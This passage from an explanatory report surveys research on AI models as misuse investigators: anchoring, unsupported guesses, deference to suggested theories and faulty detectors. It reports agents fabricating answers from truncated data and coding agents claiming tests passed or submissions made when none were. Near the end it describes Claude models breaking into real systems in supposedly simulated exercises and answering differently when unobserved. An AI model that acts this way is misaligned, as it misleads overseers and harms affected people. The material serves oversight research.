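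Models also read too much into empty search results. One version of GPT-4.1 that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed nearly every attack for which its searches returned nothing. Across all five versions, investigations that found no records led to 1,148 dismissals, of which 937, or 81.6 per cent, were correct. But 82.0 per cent of the alerts in the test were harmless, so dismissing alerts at random would have been right about as often. An empty search is therefore not enough to support a finding that an account shows no sign of data theft.

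Agents can be more likely to fabricate an answer when they get incomplete data than when they get none. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail in 2,100 runs with four general-purpose agents. Depending on the model, 6 to 26 per cent of the runs ended in a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported. The type of failure mattered more than the model. When the computer refused access to a file, the agents fabricated an answer in 15 per cent of runs and admitted failure in 78 per cent. When a tool silently returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38 per cent. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

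That 38 per cent probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it had nothing to cut. To test whether the content of the reply was the cause, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16 per cent when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable.

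Telling the agent to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, but it didn't help with truncated data, where the rate went from 38 to 40 per cent. An agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed, and misuse investigators will often meet such gaps. Many search tools return only the first page of results, and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing stores only some exchanges. A log export should therefore include a note of what was left out.

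### A citation that nobody can look up

To test for correct guesses directly, Yun, Kim and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, 2026) withheld one small piece of evidence from two models and checked whether the models still claimed to know the answer.

The evidence came from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which agents handle payments and account details for a user. The agents were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agent was supposed to write a short explanation and list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as in-3. The researchers applied a fixed rule to 96 saved runs to pick one action and one value from each, such as the account number in a transfer. The rule found a suitable action in 64 of the 96 runs, and those became the test cases.

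Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna then acted as investigators and answered three questions about each case:

1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which documents or tool results that the agent received before the action contain the value?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite as its basis?

The question about citations needs an extra piece of evidence. Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the set of labels that the agent cited, and *m* the table that translates each label into the address of a record. The answer is then

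*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*},

which means the records that both contain the value and appear among the agent's citations. The table *m* is the evidence binding. An investigator without it can still work out *H* and read *B*, but can't connect the two unless one of them is empty or missing.

For example, in the case that Yun and colleagues call rcase-001, the agent opened a file containing a bill, and the log stored the contents at the address act-01.result. The agent then sent money to the account number on the bill and gave in-3 as its basis. When the researchers asked which record the agent had cited, Sonnet answered act-01.result both with and without the table. One row of the table lists in-3 as act-01.result, so Sonnet could find the answer there. Without the table, nothing establishes what in-3 refers to, so the same answer is a guess.

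It is a sensible guess, because the bill is the only earlier record that contains the account number. But in-3 could also have been the label of the user's request or of another document. In the contractor's case, a guess like this could decide whom the provider accuses. For example, the agent might have sent the archive to an address that appears on a web page and cited in-7. That citation would point to a planted instruction if in-7 is the web page, but to the user if in-7 is the user's message. Even with the table, a citation shows only what the agent said it relied on, which may differ from what caused the action.

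Yun and colleagues used four main measures:

- Agreement with the full record: the answer is true according to everything the researchers had, including what they hid from the investigator.
- Grounded correctness: the answer is exactly what the supplied evidence justifies. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, only an abstention counts.
- Supported finding: the answer is grounded and says something definite.
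- Justified abstention: the answer is grounded because the investigator rightly declined to decide.

Every grounded answer is therefore either a supported finding or a justified abstention. The researchers separately counted unsupported assertions, whether or not they were true. In rcase-001, Sonnet's answer agrees with the full record both with and without the table, but it counts as a supported finding only with the table. Without it, the answer is an unsupported assertion.

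In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the question about citations without the table. The two models did as follows in those cases:

| Investigator | Table supplied | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
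| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

(Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in other ways.)

Without the table, Sonnet declined to answer in only two of the 28 cases. Careless reading of the log doesn't explain this, because Sonnet correctly identified every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. Both models can also abstain. In a previous round, when they saw only the tool log, both abstained on this question in all 64 cases. Once they also saw the agent's explanation and citations, but still had no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. A label without its table seems to have the same effect as the truncated data in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, because it gives the model enough material for a plausible answer.

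The question about the user's request also tested whether the investigators would abstain. They never saw the request in the experiment with the table, so they should always have abstained. In the 64 cases without the table, Sonnet always did, but Luna made a definite claim in nine. This error is especially serious in a misuse investigation because the user's request is often the best evidence of intent.

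The table did more to ground the answers in evidence than to make them true, so a test that scored only truth would have shown little effect. Across all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's agreement with the full record from 46 to 49 and its grounded answers from 26 to 49. Luna's agreement rose from 43 to 49 and its grounded answers from 38 to 49. Most of Sonnet's improvement came from answers that were already true and now had evidence behind them.

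Even with the table, each model gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify. Yun and colleagues audited these 30 errors and 28 more from a variant with random labels in place of the original ones. The model abstained unnecessarily in 21 of them and named one record too many in 26, but it never named a record that did not exist. That is encouraging, although each case fit into about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), far less than months of an account's history. Random labels were less effective than the table, since they reduced Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

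A matching program that only searched for values and looked up labels was right in every case. Without the table, it abstained in exactly the 28 cases where it should have. The program follows the same rules that define the correct answers, so its perfect score is unsurprising, and it could not investigate anything less mechanical. But the models failed at something a short program can do, so such programs may be useful for checking findings of this kind.

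The study is small. Its 64 cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated banking environment, and two models answered each version once. No human investigators took part, so it's unclear whether people would guess less. Both models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, so an investigator that reasons first might do better than Sonnet and Luna. The result of 26 out of 28 shows what can happen when a log export keeps the agent's citations but loses the table that explains them. It doesn't measure how common unsupported findings are in real case files, because the researchers removed the table on purpose.

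### Does it matter if the finding is true?

One could object that only the truth of the conclusion matters. If the contractor did steal the files, the provider is right to close the account whatever the model's reasons, and 22 of Sonnet's 26 guesses (85 per cent) were true. This objection has some merit. Guesses that accurate are valuable in triage, and human investigators follow hunches too. A provider that ignored every inference would miss real attackers.

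But the researchers could calculate that 85 per cent only because they had the full record. In a real case nobody has it, so Sonnet's four false assertions would look just like its 22 true ones, and Luna's nine false assertions would look just like its 12 true ones. A case file with more assertions is also more likely to contain a false one. If it contained five, each with an independent 85 per cent chance of being true, at least one would be false more than half the time.

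Guesses are also most likely to be wrong about innocent people who look guilty, and a wrong accusation would hurt them. A guess is based on what usually happens, so it tends to be right in ordinary cases and wrong in unusual ones. Such people are unusual cases, like a security tester whose client really did order the test, or a company whose stolen key someone else used for an attack.

A guess presented as a finding also gives reviewers no reason to look for the missing record. If Sonnet had reported that it couldn't tell what in-3 referred to, instead of naming a record, somebody could have fetched the table and settled the matter quickly. Asking a second model would not reliably have exposed the guess, because Sonnet and Luna sometimes made the same one.

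The problem becomes serious on appeal. The contractor can challenge a sign-in record, for example by showing that the laptop had been stolen the day before, but a statement based on no record is much harder to challenge. The provider can defend such a statement only by saying that the model is usually right.

Yun and colleagues recommend recording the status of each finding next to the answer, along with the evidence the model had. In rcase-001, the answer goes from unsupported to supported once the model has the table, and later readers can tell which it was only if the file records it. Under this rule, a provider can still keep good guesses as leads, name the missing record beside each one, and obtain that record before it closes an account.

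## Do they stick to their first explanation?

Even when an investigator records a guess as a lead, it affects where they look next. If the lead is that the contractor stole the customer records, the obvious next step is to search for more signs of theft. An investigator can get stuck on an early explanation in several ways, at different points in a case.

An investigator model can anchor on the first evidence it sees. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) describes a classic experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who had just seen the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who had seen 10, although the number was irrelevant to the answer. In the contractor's case, the anchor could be the words "data theft" on the flag, or whichever session the search tool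 lists first.

The investigator can also keep pursuing its first explanation after finding no evidence for it. For example, if it suspects a stolen password and searches the sign-in history ten times without finding anything, it may search there again instead of opening the web page that the agent read just before packing the archive.

An investigator can also favour a theory that somebody else supplied, such as a colleague's note that the incident looks like last month's break-in. Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports a belief.

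These problems need different remedies. Shuffling the search results, for example, doesn't reduce the influence of a colleague's theory on the investigator. All of these problems do more harm when the investigator acts before gathering evidence, as the models in Barnes's simulation often did.

### The order of the search results

Xiao and Yu (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question whose answer they knew. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched these documents by keyword. Each search returned up to three titles with nine-word extracts, and the model could then open a document in full. To make the results directly comparable, the researchers had each model answer the same question from the same documents under different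 starting conditions.

In one world, the question is who directed an invented symposium in 2003. Three documents name the correct person and two name somebody else. The first page of results always showed one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. The researchers swapped only the order of the two candidates' documents.

Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models clearly more likely to adopt the wrong answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5, with 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for Sol. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer in about 69 per cent of runs when the misleading document came first and in about 3 per cent when it came second. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is unclear.

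When Xiao and Yu put all five relevant documents into the prompt at once, they detected no order effect in nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-Next, with an effect of 7.5 points. They acknowledge that the two conditions differ in more than the presentation, so the result doesn't show that giving an investigator everything at the start would prevent the effect.

The searching models had only three tool calls. A model that searched once and then opened one document for each candidate had used all three, so it could not see the three-to-two majority that made one answer correct. In many of these runs, the evidence was effectively tied and the order of the search results decided the answer. A careful investigator would have abstained. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89 per cent of runs, which probably explains its small effect, while Opus 5 declined in only 3 per cent. A real investigator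 will also run out of time or searches while the evidence is incomplete, and whether it accuses the contractor shouldn't depend on how a search tool sorts its results.

The models also went wrong at different stages. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43 per cent of the other 142. Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69 per cent of them. Making the models open both documents might therefore solve most of Opus 5's problem, but it would change little for Sol, which already opened both in almost every run.

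### Dead ends

To test persistence, Xiao and Yu used questions that take four documents to answer. A second trail of documents looks promising but doesn't lead to the answer. Before a model started, they filled its history with ten searches along the dead-end trail, then allowed it 12 new tool calls. Other runs began with ten irrelevant searches of about the same length to check whether any long history would have the same effect. They counted a run as a change of direction if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

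Without any history, all nine models in this test changed direction every time. The test excluded Fable 5 because its safety filter rejected the invented histories. Qwen3-Next changed direction in 87 per cent of runs after the irrelevant searches, but in only 23.5 per cent after the dead end. For seven other models, the dead end reduced the rate by between 3.6 and 17.4 points compared with the irrelevant history, including 15 points for Opus 5. MiniMax, the model most affected by the order of results, showed no effect from the dead end. A provider therefore can't assume that a model that passes one of these tests will pass the others. The test measured only where the models searched, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the dead ends caused.

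Whether the models persist doesn't seem to depend on who did the earlier work, whereas people often persist because they feel responsible for what they have already done. When the researchers described the same failed searches either as the model's own work or as a previous assistant's, they found no clear difference in any model. So if a provider hands a stalled investigation to another model with all the first one's notes, the second model may follow the same dead end. It would be safer to let the second model plan its own searches before it reads the notes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

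An investigator at a dead end may also give up too soon. In another test, the researchers rigged the first five searches to favour the dead-end trail and left the rest to the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a sixth search in only 21.5 per cent of runs. In a misuse case, stopping early could lead an investigator to clear a guilty account. Similarly, in tests by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 often dismissed attacks after its searches found nothing.

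### A theory from somebody else

In the third test, a user suggested who had written an invented set of tables, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Three first-hand records from the time named the correct author, and three later records named the wrong one. The models had eight tool calls.

A wrong suggestion lowered Sol's accuracy by 42 points compared with no suggestion, but barely affected Opus 5 and the two Sonnet models. Xiao and Yu also recorded whether each model opened any document that contradicted the suggestion, and what it answered afterwards. Fable 5 is missing from these results, again because of empty responses.

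| Model | Accuracy lost to a wrong theory (points) | Opened contrary evidence, no theory | Opened contrary evidence, wrong theory | Adopted the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 75.5% | 20.5% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 58.0% | 25.5% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 74.5% | 67.5% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% | 73.7% | 25% |
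| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% | 74.4% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no clear loss | 73.5% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear loss | 76.5% | 78.0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | no clear loss | 76.5% | 77.0% | 0% |

(The last column covers only runs with a wrong theory.)

Luna and Sol mostly failed because of what they searched for. Suggesting a name raised the share of Sol's queries that contained it from 15 to 68 per cent. A keyword search for a name returns documents that contain that name, so the models often never saw the evidence for the other author. In the 66 runs where Sol did open contrary evidence, it never followed the wrong theory. Similarly, an investigator that searches logs only for the contractor's account will find plenty about the contractor but may miss the other account that used the same stolen password.

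Qwen3-Next usually had contrary evidence in its search results but didn't open it. When given a suggestion, Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened contrary evidence about as often as they did without one, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it more often. In runs where MiniMax opened contrary evidence, it adopted the wrong answer 23 per cent of the time without a suggestion and 45 per cent of the time with one. An audit trail listing every document the investigator opened would reveal Qwen3-Next's mistake but not MiniMax's.

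The experiment can't show why the models followed the user. They may have favoured a belief once they had it, treated the user as knowledgeable or tended to agree with users. When Xiao and Yu had the models state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed clearly in only one model, which suggests the source or content of the theory matters. Models might defer more to a flag from the provider's own detector than to an unsure user, but the study didn't test that.

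These puzzles are also tiny, with documents of about 17 words. A misuse case has far more records and may have no document that settles the question, so the size of each effect could be quite different in a real investigation.

### Premature commitment in fault diagnosis

There is also evidence from longer investigations, but they concern system faults, where nobody is hiding anything. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open-weight models. Each model received alerts from a cloud application and had to propose three possible causes, naming the faulty component and the type of fault. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of failure.

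The researchers define premature commitment, which they also call anchoring, as fixing early on one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives. GPT-5 looked for models that went straight to a definite cause with fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or that planned several checks and dropped some without good reason. The definition concerns how the model investigated, regardless of where its hypothesis came from. Failing to withdraw a claim after contrary evidence and repeating the same plan without progress counted as separate failures.

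Riddell and colleagues found that premature commitment was consistently more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models, though they give no overall percentage in the text. Diagnoses with this failure were correct at least 15 percentage points less often than those without it, a relative reduction of at least 45 per cent. It was among the four failures most strongly associated with wrong answers.

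That doesn't establish that premature commitment caused the errors. A difficult fault may both leave a model with few ideas and make a wrong diagnosis more likely. The instructions for GPT-5, the judge, also treated the correct answer as context, though they said not to mark a failure merely because the diagnosis was wrong. A judge given the correct answer may be more likely to see a wrong diagnosis as rushed, as people are in hindsight. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled records and reported very high agreement, but the sample is small.

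The models were also fairly weak. The best included the correct component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36 per cent of cases on one application and 9 per cent on the other. The result is a good reason to recheck a case file that considers only one explanation, but it is little evidence of how often current models would produce such a file.

### Telling the investigator to look for contrary evidence

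The easiest remedy is to add a line to the instructions. Xiao and Yu tried two such lines with six of their models, and in every test the user proposed a wrong theory. One line told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen.

| Model | Search for evidence against: change in opening | Search for evidence against: change in accuracy | Read both sides: change in opening | Read both sides: change in accuracy |
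|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

(Changes are in percentage points, and "opening" means opening contrary evidence.)

Searching for evidence against the theory recovered 40 of the 42 points that Sol had lost. The instruction to read both sides helped Sol and Luna only about half as much, presumably because it applied only to candidates the model had already seen, and a model that has searched for one name may not know there is another.

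MiniMax read more contrary evidence under both instructions but became less accurate, while GLM-5 became much more accurate with almost no change in what it opened. A provider would misjudge both models if it checked only whether they had read both sides. It needs to test the instruction on cases with known answers, using the model it plans to deploy. The researchers call their own tests exploratory, and they did not try the instructions against misleading search orders or dead ends.

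*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions in a number game. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and proposes more triples to discover it. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers in increasing order", trying 8, 10, 12 can only confirm the guess. Trying 3, 5, 7 would expose the mistake. All eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, tended to propose triples that fitted their guess.

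The researchers tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people, one of which was to construct a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. The instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent among the six models that reasoned before answering. Among the five that did not, one instruction helped slightly and the other hurt slightly. The researchers also trained models on answers produced under one of the instructions. The habit carried over to a different puzzle without the instruction, though giving the instruction directly worked better there.

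Searching for what a theory predicts is not always biased. Jhaveri and colleagues note that such a test can refute a guess that is too broad. In the contractor's case, looking for a completed transfer is a sensible test of the theory that the archive left the server, because the search could easily show that the transfer failed. Looking for another suspicious question in the account's history is a much weaker test, since an innocent security tester would also have asked many such questions.

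In two setups that Tsegai and colleagues tested on security alerts, models that reconsidered their own verdicts introduced more errors than they corrected. In the first, the model reviewed its own decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. In the second, it wrote questions to check its decisions, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132. The models changed their minds too easily, and in the first setup 74 of the 95 changes came without any new record. In AIDA, by contrast, the separate agent that makes the final decision corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. This suggests that a review should take place outside the original conversation and that the reviewer should be able to ask for more evidence.

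### Keeping the theory from most of the analysts

A provider can also stop a theory from reaching most of its investigators. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An employee's fault report often includes a guess about the cause. The system removes the guess, rewrites the report as a neutral description of what happened and gives it to four model analysts, each in its own session. A fifth analyst also receives the guess and must look for evidence for and against it. The system then merges and ranks the explanations, giving extra weight to those that several analysts found independently.

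In one of the 12 past incidents used for testing, a truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The software checked for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its limit, which switched the check off. The employee had noticed the excess speed but blamed the speed control. A single agent that read the original report followed the employee's theory in all three of its explanations. One of the analysts that hadn't seen the theory found the real cause, but it ranked only third in the final list, probably because no other analyst had found it.

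An employee's guess shouldn't simply be thrown away. In another incident, only the analyst that had received the guess found the correct explanation, and both human experts gave it the highest mark.

The system named the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 incidents, and the single agent in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the system and $0.94 for the single agent. The system succeeded in three incidents where the single agent failed, and failed in one where the single agent succeeded. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. The system also differed from the single agent in its number of analysts, their methods and its budget, and Seegers and colleagues did not test the effect of withholding the theory separately.

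Xiao and Yu's experiment included runs without a suggestion, which measure the effect of withholding a theory more directly, though no fifth analyst was there to follow up the theory. Hiding a wrong theory from Luna raised accuracy by 43.5 points, while hiding a correct one lowered it by 30.5. On those figures, telling Luna the theory would improve accuracy only if it were right more than about 59 per cent of the time. A trusted colleague might well be right that often, but the label on a raw flag would not be if only about one flagged account in a hundred is guilty, as in the contractor's example.

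The same arrangement would be easy to try in a misuse investigation. Most analysts would read only a neutral description, such as that the agent packed a folder of customer records and ran a command to send it to an outside address. One analyst would also see the label "data theft" and have to look for evidence for and against it. The neutral description has to include every observed fact, because the analyst in the truck case needed to know about the brief excess speed to find the cause.

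But removing the label doesn't help much if the detector has already chosen the evidence. A case file that contains only the contractor's three suspicious sessions still suggests theft, whatever its title. The analysts also need to be able to search the rest of the account's history, including the ordinary work between those sessions.

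## What happens when the evidence itself is wrong or contradictory?

Searching the rest of the contractor's history helps only if the search returns accurate information. An investigator model seldom works from raw events alone. It often receives a detector's verdict, another model's summary and the investigated model's own explanation of its actions. In the security workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues tested, for example, the model based its verdict on a summary of the search results. If such a summary records that the contractor's agent sent the archive but omits the failed connection, the model can't recover that detail through careful reasoning. It would need another search, which the workflow allowed only once.

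### Four detectors, some of them wrong

In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) falsified some of an investigator's sources. The data describe network connections from a 2017 laboratory exercise, some harmless and the rest from five kinds of attack. Four detectors classified each connection. Two were almost perfect, one was right 99.3 per cent of the time, and one, which could only label connections "benign" or "anomalous", was right 81.3 per cent of the time.

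Zhang then made one, two or three of the four detectors give the same wrong answer, either calling an attack harmless or calling a harmless connection an attack. The investigators were small open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They received all four verdicts and each detector's stated confidence, then named the type of connection or abstained.

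With no bad detectors, the two main models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were right at least 97 per cent of the time. One bad detector cut that to between 50 and 72 per cent, and three cut it to 13 per cent or less, even when the models reasoned step by step.

These figures count every abstention as an error, which makes the models look worse than they were. With one bad detector, Qwen adopted the false answer only 2 per cent of the time and mostly abstained. When two detectors are wrong in the same way, abstaining may well be the right response. With three wrong detectors, the models adopted the false answer in roughly 40 to 60 per cent of cases, which is much more dangerous than abstaining. But an investigator that sees only the verdicts has little chance of noticing that three agreeing detectors are all wrong.

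A single confident but wrong detector mostly caused abstention too. Qwen 7B abstained on 1 per cent of connections when Zhang set the detector's stated confidence to 50 per cent, and on 13 per cent when it was set to 99 per cent. The larger Qwen 14B abstained more at every confidence level. No model adopted the false answer more often as the detector's confidence rose. One faulty tool could therefore create a lot of unnecessary work for human reviewers without producing many false accusations.

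Llama also struggled when unaltered detectors disagreed. It abstained on 63 per cent of the 300 such connections that Zhang picked, although a simple vote weighted by the detectors' accuracy was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The models seem to have mostly counted verdicts. When they adopted a false answer, 95 per cent of their explanations cited the number of detectors that agreed. That number is weak evidence if the detectors can fail together, as three classifiers trained on the same mislabelled examples might.

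### Testing the answers against raw data

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, works in four steps:

1. Ignore the detectors' stated confidence and give each one an equal vote, because a broken detector can be wrong with 99 per cent confidence.
2. Measure the disagreement. If *s*(*y*) is the share of detectors whose output fits answer *y*, the disagreement is *C* = 1 − max *s*(*y*).
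3. Compare the connection's raw measurements, which the detectors can't alter, with known examples of each type.
4. Accept the vote if *C* is at most 0.25 and the comparison supports the same answer. Otherwise, pass the case to a fixed rule or a language model.

The comparison uses a trust score. For a connection *x* and a possible answer *y*, it is

*T*(*x*, *y*) = min dist(*x*, *X*(*y′*)) / dist(*x*, *X*(*y*)),

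where *X*(*y*) is the set of known examples of *y*, and the minimum covers every answer *y′* other than *y*. A score above 1 means that the connection is closer to known examples of *y* than to those of any other type.

Suppose three detectors classify a connection as harmless and the fourth classifies it as a flooding attack. The disagreement is 0.25, which is too low to trigger a review by itself. But the connection is 2 units from the nearest known flood, 6 from the nearest harmless example and further from everything else. The trust score is 6/2 = 3 for a flood and 2/6 = 0.33 for harmless, so the case still goes to review. The fixed rule then picks whichever of the two leading answers has the higher trust score, here the flood, and abstains if neither score exceeds 1.

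| Method | No bad detectors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, verdicts only | 100 | 64–72 | 29–34 | 7–8 |
| Llama 8B, verdicts only | 97 | 50–54 | 16–21 | 0 |
| Remedy with Qwen 7B | 100 | 100 | 91–92 | 87–88 |
| Remedy with Llama 8B | 100 | 100 | 89–90 | 84 |
| Remedy with fixed rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80–83 |
| Raw-data comparison as a fifth vote | 100 | 100 | 86–87 | 53–54 |
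| Raw-data comparison alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(Accuracy in per cent. The ranges cover faults that stay with the same detectors and faults that move between them.)

The fixed rule matched or beat the language models unless three of the four detectors were wrong. Even then, only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant advantage for a model. The models sometimes misread the comparison. In 100 cases, 94 of them from Llama, they adopted the false answer although the trust score pointed to the right one, and 91 per cent of their explanations still cited the comparison.

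More evidence also made results worse in some cases. An earlier version of the remedy weighted each detector by its estimated reliability. When two detectors kept making the same mistake, their agreement made them look reliable, and the rule's accuracy fell from 100 to 77 per cent. In a pilot with three bad detectors, Zhang showed the model a probability calculated from their outputs, and the model followed the false majority almost every time. A case file should therefore list the sources behind each summary, so that nobody counts the summary as additional evidence.

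In the last row of the table, the comparison alone was right every time. The detectors and language models added nothing to it, so these results mainly show that a perfect independent source is useful.

### When the independent check is wrong

Zhang then mislabelled 5 to 30 per cent of the known examples, which cut the comparison's accuracy to between 90 and 59 per cent. With at most one bad detector, the remedy was only about as accurate as the comparison itself, even when all four detectors were right. Treating the comparison as a fifth vote kept accuracy at 98 per cent or more in these cases, because the detectors could outvote it. With two or three bad detectors, the remedy did better than the fifth vote. With three, models using the remedy scored between 81 and 52 per cent, against 27 to 7 per cent with the fifth vote.

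The best arrangement therefore depends on how often the detectors fail together and how often the check is wrong, so a provider would have to measure both. The fixed rule also failed more safely than Qwen. With at most one bad detector, it abstained on 87 to 92 per cent of the connections that the comparison got wrong, whereas Qwen nearly always adopted the wrong answer.

The trust score probably won't carry over to questions of intent, since a hired security tester's commands can look just like a thief's. The principle of testing a claim against a record that its source can't change should carry over better. For the contractor's archive, that record could be the outside server's log of incoming files.

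### Do larger models handle this better?

Zhang did not test any frontier models, and larger models may weigh evidence differently. There is some evidence from general tasks unrelated to misuse. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced correct information in tool results with plausible errors. Across 14 models, agents repeated the error in 68.0 per cent of web-search cases, 40.1 per cent of cases with another model's summary and 35.5 per cent of calculations. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 took only the search test and repeated the error about half the time, including on 33 to 40 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

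Zhang's models rarely followed a single wrong detector, presumably because three others contradicted it. The agents in the search test often had only their own knowledge to check the false result against. An investigator reading a stranger's log doesn't have that knowledge, so a single false summary could be more persuasive than several conflicting verdicts. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading tool results can leave an agent worse off than if it had no evidence.

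Reviewers may not learn that a model's reasoning mentioned conflicting evidence. Only 4.2 per cent of the answers that repeated an error from a search or calculation included a warning to the user. When two Qwen models repeated a calculation error, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of cases. Telling six models to verify conflicting results reduced the rate at which they repeated errors from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent in searches and from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent in calculations. Labelling false search results as low in reliability reduced the rate in searches to 70.3 per cent.

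A model may not look at a warning even when one is available. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen models a tool that classified research papers and a separate score they could request that flagged the classifier's likely mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the classifier at least 97.6 per cent of the time. In 83 per cent of cases it made a single call, to the classifier, and never requested the score. A provider should put such warnings next to the verdict.

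Larger models also often carry on when their sources conflict. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models pairs of almost identical tasks. In one pair, a file's own data and an official register agreed on the file's version in the first task but disagreed in the second. A model passed only if it completed the first task and declined or asked for clarification in the second. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight categories, with an average pass rate of 28 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 40 per cent, while a model acting at random would score at most 25 per cent on average. Models mostly failed by carrying on despite the conflict. Zhang's models had "abstain" on their list of possible answers, which may partly explain why they abstained so readily.

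### The investigated model's own account

The contractor's agent might report that it was only making a backup. That statement is testimony, which shows what the agent wrote and gives an investigator something to check but doesn't prove the agent's motive. The same is true of the agent's reasoning and its answers to later questions.

Final reports can be wrong about plain facts as well as motives. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports with their logs, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The average report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions. But one agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none, and another reported a code submission that it had never made. The further an agent departed from its plan, the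 more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it did. A model may also misjudge whether the log supports a report's claims. In a sample of 99 claims, a model found support in the log for 67 per cent, and a human reader for 36 per cent.

In September 2026, Anthropic corrected its interpretation of why its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. In July, it had reported that the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

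Anthropic then tested the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation. It restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original log and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief had been the main reason for the attack, weakening it should have made more difference. Follow-up questions were less useful because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

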